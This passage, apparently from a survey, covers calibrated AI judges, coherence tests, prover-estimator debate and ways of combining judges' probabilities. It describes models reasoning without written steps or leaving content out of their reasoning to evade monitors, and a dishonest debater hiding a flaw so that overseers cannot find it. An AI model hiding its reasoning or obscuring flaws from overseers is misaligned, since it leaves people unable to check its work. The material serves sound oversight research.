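| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.940 | 0.211 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.954 | not reported | 0.012 |
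| FuturixAI's judge | 0.972 | 0.073 | 0.011 |

The process reward model here is the same one that Park and colleagues found so overconfident. The problems differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but part of the overconfidence may come from reading the model's score as a chance of success. The score doesn't depend on which model will continue the solution, and a valid step in a very hard problem should score high for validity even though success is unlikely.

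An ECE of 0.011 is small for one step. But if every reported probability in a twenty-step argument were too high by that amount, their product would be 0.45 instead of 0.36.

### Confidence after every sentence

Outside mathematics, steps are harder to define, so some researchers attach confidence to sentences. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write factual answers with a confidence rating from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model graded each sentence against web pages, and training used a version of the log score to reward ratings close to those grades. Tan and colleagues class this among methods that treat accuracy as secondary to calibration. That priority could encourage a model to write only sentences that are easy to rate. But Zhang and colleagues also rewarded informative answers, and found that length and factual accuracy were maintained.

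On fixed texts about three kinds of topic, a version of Llama 3 8B trained by reinforcement learning had a calibration error of 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.22 to 0.30 for the best earlier method, which writes several answers and checks whether they agree. The ranking hardly improved, with a correlation between confidence and factual accuracy of 0.57 to 0.65 for the trained model and 0.57 to 0.64 for the earlier method. Training mainly corrected the scale of the confidence scores and made them about twenty times faster to get. Combining the two methods raised the correlation by about 5 points, so each detects errors that the other misses.

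Zhang and colleagues define the number as the estimated probability that the sentence is correct, but the training target was a mark between 0 and 1, so the number is partly a grade. GPT-4o gave the marks in the tests, so the results show agreement with GPT-4o's judgement of the evidence. The training also rated each sentence separately, without assuming that the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the numbers wouldn't give the probability that the whole answer is true.

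### Checking probabilities against each other

Unlike these measurements, coherence tests don't need anyone to know which steps are right, because they only compare a judge's probabilities with each other. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and a conjunction can't be more likely than any of its parts. If a judge gives 0.7 to "this step is valid" and 0.6 to "this step is not valid", its two errors must total at least 0.3, whatever the truth.

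In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran such tests on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and on Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 cases, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, one sentence might imply another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked the models separately whether it applied and whether it didn't, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

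| Judge | Average miss from 1 | Said no to both | Said yes to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |
| Qwen, token probability | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |

With token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs, so a filter built on these probabilities could depend heavily on how the developer phrased the question. Both models also broke a rule equivalent to the one for conjunctions, that "the label is A" can't be more likely than "the label is not B". The first statement's probability was higher by more than 0.05 in 8% of these checks for Jev and 15% for Qwen's token probabilities.

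These tests can reveal a calibration error without any known answers. Exactly one of three labels applies, so the probabilities given to the labels should average one third. Jev's averaged 0.38, so they were too high overall.

Frontier models handle the simple tests well. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that seven of them gave probabilities that added up to 1 almost exactly, and then tried a harder test. One question asks whether a textile plant will close. A newspaper of unknown reliability has reported that it won't. The correct probability that the paper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the paper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance must be

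$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307.$$

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the number its other answers implied. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models did worse, especially when the claim was a conjunction of subclaims and the evidence was expressed in words like "usually". In those cases, the average gap was equivalent to about 4 points near a probability of one half for GPT-6.1 Sol and about 19 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. More reasoning didn't make a model more coherent. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, wrote about forty times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and was no better.

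Incoherence was a useful warning of error. For every model, answers with a large gap between the credence in the whole claim and the credence computed from its parts were two to five times as far from the truth as coherent answers, although part of this is unavoidable, since two conflicting numbers can't both be right. The gap doesn't indicate which number is more accurate. When the two clearly conflicted, the number computed from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Over all the questions, it was closer less than half the time for every model. Breaking a claim into parts can show where a judge is unsure, but it doesn't by itself give a better credence in the whole.

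Passing the tests proves little, since a judge can pass the first one by giving 0.5 to every claim and its negation, or by giving 0.98 to a false claim and 0.02 to its negation. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that testing claims in pairs can't show that all of a model's probabilities are consistent as a whole. For example, a judge might give three claims a probability of 0.5 each, and give any two of them a 0.9 chance of differing in truth value. Each pair is coherent on its own, but at most two of the three pairs can differ, so the average chance of differing can't exceed two thirds.

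### When there are no written steps

A judge can rate only the steps that a model writes down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, including the need to reason in writing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. Earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

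The trend will probably continue, because *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text.

Whether a judge can rely on an explanation written afterwards depends on what it is checking. A written proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, so a developer can ask for a full proof afterwards and have a judge rate its steps. But if the judge is checking why an agent wants to delete a file, an explanation written afterwards may have little to do with the actual reason. The judge could correctly assign a high credence to every sentence in it and still miss that reason.

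## Debate in which one side puts probabilities on the other's claims

When a judge rates each step of an argument, a model trained to win the judge's approval could learn to divide its argument so that nobody can tell which step is wrong. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to prevent this by training a second model to look for the flaw. The two models argue about an answer, and a person decides which one won.

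In recursive debate, the models narrow a large disagreement to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. A second model reviews the change and claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function line by line, and the reviewer disputes a single call to a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can then settle the debate by checking the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

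The 2018 paper proved that a person with limited time could judge very hard questions this way, but the proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates between people on physics questions.

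The simplest example uses a number $N$ that is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that $N$ is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them efficiently on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that $N$ is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt N$ into ten intervals and makes a separate claim for each one that it contains no factor of $N$. The smaller prime lies in one of the intervals, so exactly one of the ten claims is false.

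The honest debater has to choose one claim to dispute. If the factor is equally likely to be in each of the ten intervals, the honest debater chooses correctly one time in ten. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen interval into ten again. After $d$ rounds, the chance that the chosen interval contains the factor is $1/10^d$. The person almost always ends up checking a small interval that has no factor in it, and the dishonest debater wins.

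The judge cannot safely reject an argument just because the opponent is sure it contains a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other says must fail somewhere, and almost every step that anyone checks is correct.

A debater can hide a flaw without using number theory. To defend a false claim $F$, the debater can pick any statement $A$ that seems about 50% likely and argue for two claims, "$A$ is true" and "if $A$ is true, then $F$ is true". Exactly one of them is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, so after ten rounds the false claim is one of 1,024.

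Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The honest arguments were also long. In two arguments that they had written less than half of, each with about 30 claims, the debaters' largest disagreement over a final claim was roughly 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to side with the honest debater.

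One solution is to make the prover, the debater defending the answer, write out the whole argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a 2024 protocol of this kind, in which the prover gives a probability for each next step of a computation and the opponent accepts or disputes that probability. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but the full argument may be far too long to write.

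### Answering with probabilities

Barnes and Christiano let debaters state probabilities and scored them with a proper scoring rule. Without that rule, a debater that gave 99.99% to a claim whose correct probability was 98% would look better 98% of the time than an honest opponent that gave 98%. But the rule didn't help anyone find a flaw hidden in an argument.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the opponent, now called the estimator, only gives probabilities for the prover's claims and never chooses one to dispute. The prover has to show that the probabilities are wrong.

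1. The prover answers a yes/no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no at random with that probability, and the prover gets a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also divides the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. This determines the probability of each subclaim and also how likely they are to fail together.
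4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether the original claim would hold. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for that subclaim.
6. After $d$ rounds, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and the estimator's last probability is compared with the verdict.

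Let $p$ be the estimator's probability for the current claim, and let $m$ be 1 if the claim holds in the random draw and 0 otherwise. Let $a$ be $1$ if the prover said "too low", $-1$ for "too high" and 0 for "about right". With $k$ rounds left, counting the current one, the prover's reward is

$$r^k\,a\,(m-p),$$

where $r$ is a number below 1. The stakes therefore grow by a factor of $1/r$ each round, and the person's verdict at the end has a weight of 1. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Step 4 is a coherence test like those in section 5, except that here the estimator pays for being incoherent.

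In the prime number example, the estimator can run the fast test, so it gives "$N$ is prime" a probability of 0. It gives a probability of 1/10 to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one interval contains the factor, so each separate claim that an interval has no factor gets a probability of 0.9. The estimator is consistent because all ten combinations imply that $N$ is composite.

Suppose the prover picks an interval and says that 0.9 is too low. If it can't locate the factor, it is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 (times the current weight), but loses 0.9 one time in ten, so its average gain is zero. With $q$ intervals, the estimator is usually off by only $1/q$, and by about $1/q^2$ after another such split.

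An estimator limited to yes or no couldn't defend itself like this. If it accepted all ten claims, it would have to accept that $N$ is prime, contradicting its first answer. If it rejected one at random, it would usually reject a true claim, and the prover could pick that one. Probabilities let the estimator express that there is a flaw without locating it.

### Stability

The same freedom lets a dishonest estimator attack a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. The damage depends on the argument's structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\epsilon$ in the probabilities of its subclaims, even correlated errors, can change the probability of the main claim by at most $\rho\epsilon$.

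Suppose 20 studies support a drug, and the conclusion that it works stands unless at least five of them are wrong. All 20 are in fact right, but the estimator gives each a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. The expected number of wrong studies is then $20\epsilon$. Since the conclusion fails only when there are at least five,

$$P(\text{conclusion fails})\le\frac{20\epsilon}{5}=4\epsilon,$$

so $\rho=4$. The estimator can reach this limit by claiming that the studies fail in groups of exactly five.

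If the conclusion needs all $q$ subclaims, as in a proof where every step matters, the estimator can claim that exactly one subclaim fails whenever the conclusion does. The conclusion then fails with probability $q\epsilon$, so $\rho=q$.

The table gives the prover's expected rewards and shows why the protocol needs stability. The prover correctly says that the drug works, and there is one round of 20 studies before a person checks one of them. With $r=1/4$, the weights are 1/16 for the initial reward, 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the person's verdict.

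| Estimator's probabilities | Initial reward | Consistency | Person's verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1, each study 1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Drug 0.2, each study 1 | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Drug 0.2, each study 0.8 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |
| Drug 0.2, each study 0.96, all studies needed | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.0525 |

In the second row, the estimator lies about the drug but is honest about the studies, and it is penalized for the contradiction. In the third row, it spreads the lie consistently over the studies and is penalized by the same amount when the person checks one. Either way, it would have done better by being honest. But if the conclusion needs all 20 studies, a doubt of only 0.04 about each is enough to support the lie. The prover then ends up with less than it gets from an honest estimator, so the estimator gains by lying.

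Setting $r=1/\rho$ prevents this. To stay consistent, the estimator has to pass at least $1/\rho$ of its error down to some subclaim, while the stakes rise by a factor of $\rho$, so it can't reduce the penalty for a lie by spreading it across subclaims. However, this setting also reduces the reward for honesty. If all 20 studies are needed, $r$ has to be 1/20, and an honest prover facing an honest estimator earns only 1/400 instead of 1/16.

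### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two properties. The first, completeness, is that an honest prover can do well. If it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is $\rho$-stable, its expected reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

however much computing power the estimator has.

Soundness is the corresponding protection against a dishonest prover. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward over all questions to at most

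$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is a margin that becomes arbitrarily small given enough computing power for the estimator. Since this limit rises with the share of questions the prover gets right, training should favour correct answers, though the right side may still lose a particular debate. Soundness doesn't require a stable argument, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by making its argument fragile.

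The estimator needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

steps, where $n$ is the length of the question and each step may consult the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as comparable to the prover's own computing power, which is reasonable only when $q$ is small. The factor $2^{3q}$ is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about $10^{18}$ for the 20 studies. The margin $\eta$ also has to be smaller than $1/\rho^{d+1}$, because otherwise it hides the difference between a right and a wrong answer. This is an upper bound, so an actual estimator might need much less.

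For stable arguments, the protocol can greatly reduce the amount of training needed. If a debater picks subclaims at random, it takes about $q^d$ debates to reach the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that their protocol needs about $\rho^d$. For three rounds of 20 subclaims, that is 64 debates with $\rho=4$ instead of 8,000. When every subclaim is necessary, $\rho=q$ and the protocol doesn't reduce the number of debates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a protocol meant to be close to the best possible for each individual argument.

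The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists, not how to find it. It starts with equal probabilities for every combination of subclaims and adjusts them whenever some test based on the prover's behaviour can distinguish them from the truth. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test works. The resulting probabilities meet a stronger form of calibration, because the prover can't find any group of claims on which they are systematically wrong. But each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

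### The corrected theorem

The original June 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The 23 July 2026 version corrects it and changes the definition of stability, the rewards and the compute bound. The original definition limited the error in each subclaim's probability given the outcomes of earlier subclaims, and required the error in the main claim to be smaller than that limit. The new definition limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability, allows errors to be correlated and lets them grow by any known factor $\rho$.

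For example, a conclusion might need two out of three subclaims, all of which are true. If an estimator doubts each by 0.1 independently, the conclusion fails with probability 0.028, so the error shrinks. If the estimator claims that they fail in pairs, while still doubting each by 0.1, the probability is 0.15, and $\rho$ is 1.5 under the new definition. For a conclusion that depends on any of its subclaims, $\rho$ can never be below 1, because the estimator can always claim that everything the conclusion needs fails together.

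*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the original version, proposes voting over many independent pieces of evidence to achieve stability. It acknowledges that people would need some reason to believe the evidence is independent, since the protocol can't check this.

### Objections

In the discussion of that summary, Beth Barnes objected that the protocol rejects honest arguments if they are fragile. It is easy to protect against obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but harder to accept the honest ones that look the same. Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. A proof that a primality test works may need every one of its steps, just like the false argument about intervals, but the debaters understand the proof well enough to spot a wrong step quickly. Barnes would like a protocol that uses this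 difference.

Irving replied that the prover needs a stable, compact argument whose subclaims it can answer. He agreed that the question needs more experiments, including debates between people.

Barnes's criticism was partly of the original definition of stability, which excluded any argument whose errors add up. The new definition admits such arguments, but the reward for honesty shrinks to $1/q^{d+1}$, so the objection remains, though it is now about how small that reward is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which a computer checks the mathematical subclaims and only the less exact ones are left to debate. That would help with proofs, but not with a fragile argument about history or physics.

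Charlie Steiner raised a different problem, the possibility that people's judgements are systematically biased. Suppose people accept "90% of patients survive" but reject "10% of patients die", though the two are equivalent. The prover chooses the subclaims, so it can steer the debate from one wording to the other. An estimator that gives both statements the same probability loses when a person judges the second. If it predicts the person's verdict instead, it loses the consistency check.

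Irving accepted that this is a big issue. In his reply, he separated the safety of debate into two questions: whether the result would be safe if people judged every branch of the argument, and whether training on debates leads to that result. Biased judgement can make the result unsafe even if people judge every branch, though some protocols may withstand some kinds of bias. Steiner's objection doesn't depend on the definition of stability, so the correction doesn't weaken it.

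Another commenter asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the guarantee then fails, because the estimator has to know what the prover knows. It might, for example, if the two are similar models and the estimator can read the prover's reasoning. *How to Avoid Debate* describes the assumption of two equally capable models as potentially unrealistic, and studies proofs that need only one model. Reading the prover's reasoning will also help less if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as AISI has found.

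### An attempt to train it

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first full implementation with language models. The experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both debaters started as copies of the same small Llama model, with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the person who judges the last claim. The estimator trained on the Brier score in every iteration, while the prover trained by reinforcement learning only in every fifth, because the theory assumes that the estimator has adapted to the prover.

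Neither debater learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and its Brier score fluctuated throughout training. The prover behaved much like the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did little better. In a sample debate after training, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

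Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale, because rewards that make honesty the best strategy don't necessarily give training a usable signal. These experiments are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true. The protocol depends on dividing a question into relevant parts, so experiments with a model that can't do this don't properly test it. The debates were also shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so they don't show whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. The experiments also used the earlier version of the protocol, since the paper came out a month before the correction.

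### Whether debate improves people's credences

Experiments with people have mostly used a simpler kind of debate, in which a person listens to both sides and then states a confidence. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each participant judged whether factual claims about the disease were true and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and in another 448, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Participants could ask questions before giving a final answer.

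| Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The single adviser persuaded participants whether or not it was right. Participants who had been wrong ended up right 75% of the time when a correct adviser opposed them, but those who had been right stayed right only 49% of the time when a wrong adviser opposed them.

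The Brier scores improve after debate, but they aren't good. Someone who was right 70.1% of the time and always stated 70% confidence would score 0.21, which is better than the participants' 0.231. More than half of the improvement comes from participants being right more often. The rest suggests somewhat better confidence judgments, though participants were still overconfident when they stated confidence above 80%.

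In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged questions about a story while debaters revealed short quotations from it. After debates between people, the judges' expected calibration error was 0.11. They tended to be underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. The overconfidence above 90% appeared in every format, with human or AI debaters and with single advisers. Anyone who accepted only the most confident verdicts would therefore be selecting the ones whose stated probabilities were too high.

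*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also scored its 21 human judges with the Brier score. Their accuracy and calibration varied less from person to person after debates than after hearing a single adviser, mainly because some judges were much better than others at resisting a wrong adviser.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% ($p=0.028$), and highly confident judgements were more reliable afterwards. Accuracy on related topics was 50.6% before debate and 58.4% after, which the study reports as the benefit carrying over, but with a $p$-value of 1.0 this comparison provides no evidence of a benefit.

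AI judges weaker than the debaters didn't correct themselves in the same way. Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic about AI judges, which reached 69.8% accuracy after debates and 78.5% when told to play people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. Those figures are final accuracies, though, and a judge can score well without having changed its mind.

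## Combining probabilities from several judges

A developer who doesn't trust a single judge can ask several and combine their answers. If judges A and B each give a proof a 0.6 probability of being correct and judge C gives it 0.05, the combined probability depends heavily on the rule used to combine them.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Two of the three are above one half | "Correct" |
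| Mean probability | (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.05)/3 | 0.42 |
| Mean log-odds | (0.41 + 0.41 − 2.94)/3 = −0.71 | 0.33 |
| Learned, if A and B nearly always agree | 0.5 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.41 − 2.94 = −2.54 | 0.07 |
| Learned, if C is usually too extreme | 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.2 × 2.94 = 0.22 | 0.56 |

The vote doesn't reflect that A and B are barely above a coin flip while C is nearly sure. The log-odds of a probability $r$ are $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, which is 0 at one half and grows without limit in magnitude as $r$ approaches 0 or 1, so averaging log-odds gives extreme reports more influence than averaging probabilities does. If C reported 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the mean probability would fall only from 0.42 to 0.40, but the probability converted back from the mean log-odds would fall from 0.33 to 0.06. That is useful if C has found an error in the proof and harmful if C is just overconfident. If a judge reports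 exactly 0, the log-odds method gives a combined probability of 0, whatever probabilities below 1 the other judges report.

Neither average can go beyond the most extreme report. If all three judges say 0.8, both averages are 0.8, which is right if the judges noticed the same evidence. But if each judge started from even odds and found separate evidence, their odds of 4 to 1 should be multiplied, giving $4\times4\times4=64$ to 1, or a probability of 0.985. You can't tell from the three numbers alone which case applies.

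A learned combination uses labelled cases to find out. It is the logistic fit from section 3 with several inputs:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+\sum_i w_i\ln\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}.$$

With $a=0$ and three judges, weights of one third give the log-odds mean, and weights of 1 treat the judges as separate evidence.

### Why a judge worse than chance can help

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against the common practice of keeping only the most accurate judges. If judges vote only yes or no and their errors are independent given the truth, a "yes" from a judge that is right with probability $a$ should add $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ to the log-odds, and a "no" should subtract the same amount. This weight is zero only for a judge that is right 50% of the time. A judge that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. One that is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so its "yes" counts as evidence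 for "no", and it is just as informative as the first judge.

When both answers are equally likely beforehand, the chance that the best weighted vote is wrong is at most

$$\frac12\prod_k\sqrt{1-(2a_k-1)^2}.$$

Each judge that reports either 70% or 30% multiplies this limit by 0.92, and fifty of them bring it below 1%. Li also proves that, with ideal calibration, an extra judge can't raise the expected Brier or log loss, because it can always be left out of the combination. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights from a limited number of labels, so an extra judge can increase the loss.

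The experiments compared full panels with the five most accurate judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers. Li used half of the labelled pairs to correct the combined probability, and the table shows the log loss on the other half.

| Test set | Judges in full panel | Full panel | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
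| LLMBar | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Before the correction, the smaller panel was better. On JudgeBench its log loss was 0.59, compared with 1.22 for the full panel, whose weighted vote was badly overconfident.

The corrected losses are suspiciously low. On JudgeBench, a plain majority vote was right 70.4% of the time before the correction and 100% after it. A correction that only rescales a probability can't reorder the pairs, so it could reach 100% only if the votes already ranked every pair perfectly or if nearly all the recorded labels were the same. The second is much more likely, and the correction could then succeed by always predicting that label, regardless of the votes. Giving that label a probability of 0.999 would produce a log loss of 0.001, lower than any full panel's. One of the more flexible corrections had a loss of exactly 0.001 on all four sets. Li attributes that to overfitting,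 but overfitting should make predictions on new pairs worse. The theorem stands, but these losses are weak evidence that large panels work better.

Li also advises removing judges that are reliably below chance, although the theorem implies they are useful if given negative weight. Removing them may still be sensible, because a judge might be below chance for a temporary reason, such as a program that misreads its output format. Once somebody fixed the program, the negative weight would make the combined probability less accurate.

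### Fifteen models against a betting market

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared several rules for combining models' probabilities on questions from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Fifteen models, from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, gave probabilities for 254 yes/no questions without searching the web. Some models may have learned the answers to older questions during training, so the main comparison uses only the 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025. The rules with learned weights were fitted to 160 earlier questions.

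| Rule | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.63 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 | 0.66 |
| Mean probability | 0.313 | 0.50 |
| Median probability | 0.343 | not reported |
| 0.5 for every question | 0.250 | 0.50 |

The log-odds mean did worse than the median. Many of the models were confidently wrong, and averaging log-odds gives confident models more weight. Only the logistic regression beat answering 0.5 every time, by a small margin.

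Douven concludes that the learned rules work by exploiting differences between the models' errors. The size of a model's weight in the regression correlated at 0.48 with the independence of its errors and at −0.08 with its accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative. But when inputs are similar, a regression fitted to only 160 cases can easily give them opposite signs by accident, so there is little reason to trust the individual weights.

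Part of the gain probably came from keeping predictions near 0.5. The regression beat the mean probability on only 46 of the 94 questions, but it avoided some very large losses. A much simpler formula, which subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function to the difference, scored 0.243. Its output is always between 0.27 and 0.73, so it can never incur a very large loss.

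The people on Manifold did much better than the models. On the 208 questions first collected, the models' mean probability scored 0.266, while the market price in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132. This comparison favors the market, because about three quarters of the questions had already resolved by then and their prices were closing prices. The comparison is fairer for the four models whose data ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the questions had resolved. Those models scored between 0.328 and 0.389, and the market price at that date scored 0.204.

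An earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues found 12 models about as accurate as 925 people in a forecasting tournament. Douven attributes the difference to the tournament's averaging of separate forecasts, whereas traders on a market see and respond to each other's estimates. The models couldn't see each other's estimates or look up the news, so the result doesn't show how a panel of newer models with search would compare.

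### Paying traders to improve a shared estimate

Judges can trade in a market too, but a market with few traders has a practical problem: someone who wants to bet may find nobody to bet against. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes an automatic bookmaker that accepts every bet. It posts a probability $r$, and any trader can replace it with a new one, $r'$. When the outcome is known, the trader receives the change in the log score (counted here so that higher is better):

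$$b\ln\frac{r'}{r}\ \text{ if the claim is true,}\qquad b\ln\frac{1-r'}{1-r}\ \text{ if it is false.}$$

The constant $b$ sets the size of the stakes. Suppose $b$ is 100 coins and the price for "the proof is correct" opens at 0.5. Judge A moves the price to 0.8, and judge B then moves it to 0.6.

| Trade | If the proof is correct | If the proof is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.5 to 0.8 | +47.0 | −91.6 |
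| B: 0.8 to 0.6 | −28.8 | +69.3 |
| Operator's total payment | 18.2 | −22.3 |

If A's credence is 0.8, it expects to gain 19.3 coins from this trade. Moving the price to 0.9 would reduce the expected gain to 14.8 coins. Reporting honestly is best for A because the log score is proper and A can't affect the score of the report it replaces.

Traders usually see this as buying shares. A buys 138.6 shares that each pay one coin if the proof is correct. The price per share rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as A buys, and A pays 91.6 coins in total. A therefore gains 47.0 coins if the proof is correct and loses 91.6 if it isn't.

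The operator's total payment depends only on the opening and closing prices, because the reports in between cancel out. For a question that opens at 0.5, the payment is at most $b\ln2$, or 69.3 coins, however many judges trade. Hanson shows more generally that the largest expected cost is $b$ times the entropy of the opening probabilities. A question that opens with a 0.01 chance that a command is dangerous costs at most 5.6 coins on average, if that chance is right. The operator could still lose 460 coins if the command is dangerous and the traders are sure of it.

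*Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) lists several companies and research projects that use such rules, including the Good Judgment Project, which ran a large forecasting tournament.

The market suits panels of similar judges because it doesn't count the same opinion twice, as long as traders allow for what the price already reflects. If a copy of A also has a credence of 0.8, the price is already there, and the copy expects to lose by moving it. But the proof of honesty covers only a single trade. A judge that expects to trade again might gain by first moving the price the wrong way, letting others follow, and then correcting it. The payments also require somebody to learn the outcome. The next section covers markets without this requirement.

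### Staking on one's own prediction

In a wagering mechanism, each judge submits a probability and a stake once, without seeing the others'. In the classic version, judge $i$ with stake $w_i$ and score $s_i$ receives

$$w_i\left(s_i-\frac{\sum_j w_js_j}{\sum_j w_j}\right).$$

The three judges from the start of the section each stake 10 coins, and each judge's score is 1 minus the Brier loss. If the proof is wrong, A and B each score 0.64 and C scores 0.9975. The average is 0.76, so A and B lose about 1.2 coins each and C gains 2.4. The payments always add up to zero.

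The stakes can also serve as weights when someone averages the probabilities. But in this version a judge that expects to beat the average should stake as much as the rules allow, and any other judge should stake nothing, so the stakes reveal little. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, change the payment to

$$w_i\,(s_i-b_{-i}-c\,w_i),$$

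where $b_{-i}$ is a benchmark computed only from the other judges' reports and stakes, and $c$ sets a cost that rises with the stake. A judge that expects to beat the benchmark by $A$ then does best to stake $A/2c$. With $c=0.01$, an expected advantage of 0.2 leads to a stake of 10, an advantage of 0.1 to a stake of 5, and a disadvantage to no stake at all. The payments no longer add up to zero, but with scores between 0 and 1 the operator can't lose more than $1/4c$, or 25 coins, on a question.

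Luo and colleagues tested this with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. For each model, a small network read its activations and learned from past payments how much to stake. The table shows the accuracy of the combined answers on medical exam questions (MedMCQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school science (ARC-Challenge). The centrally trained network could read all four models' activations.

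| Method | MedMCQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Equal weights | 76.5% | 85.2% | 87.4% |
| Stakes as weights | 81.2% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
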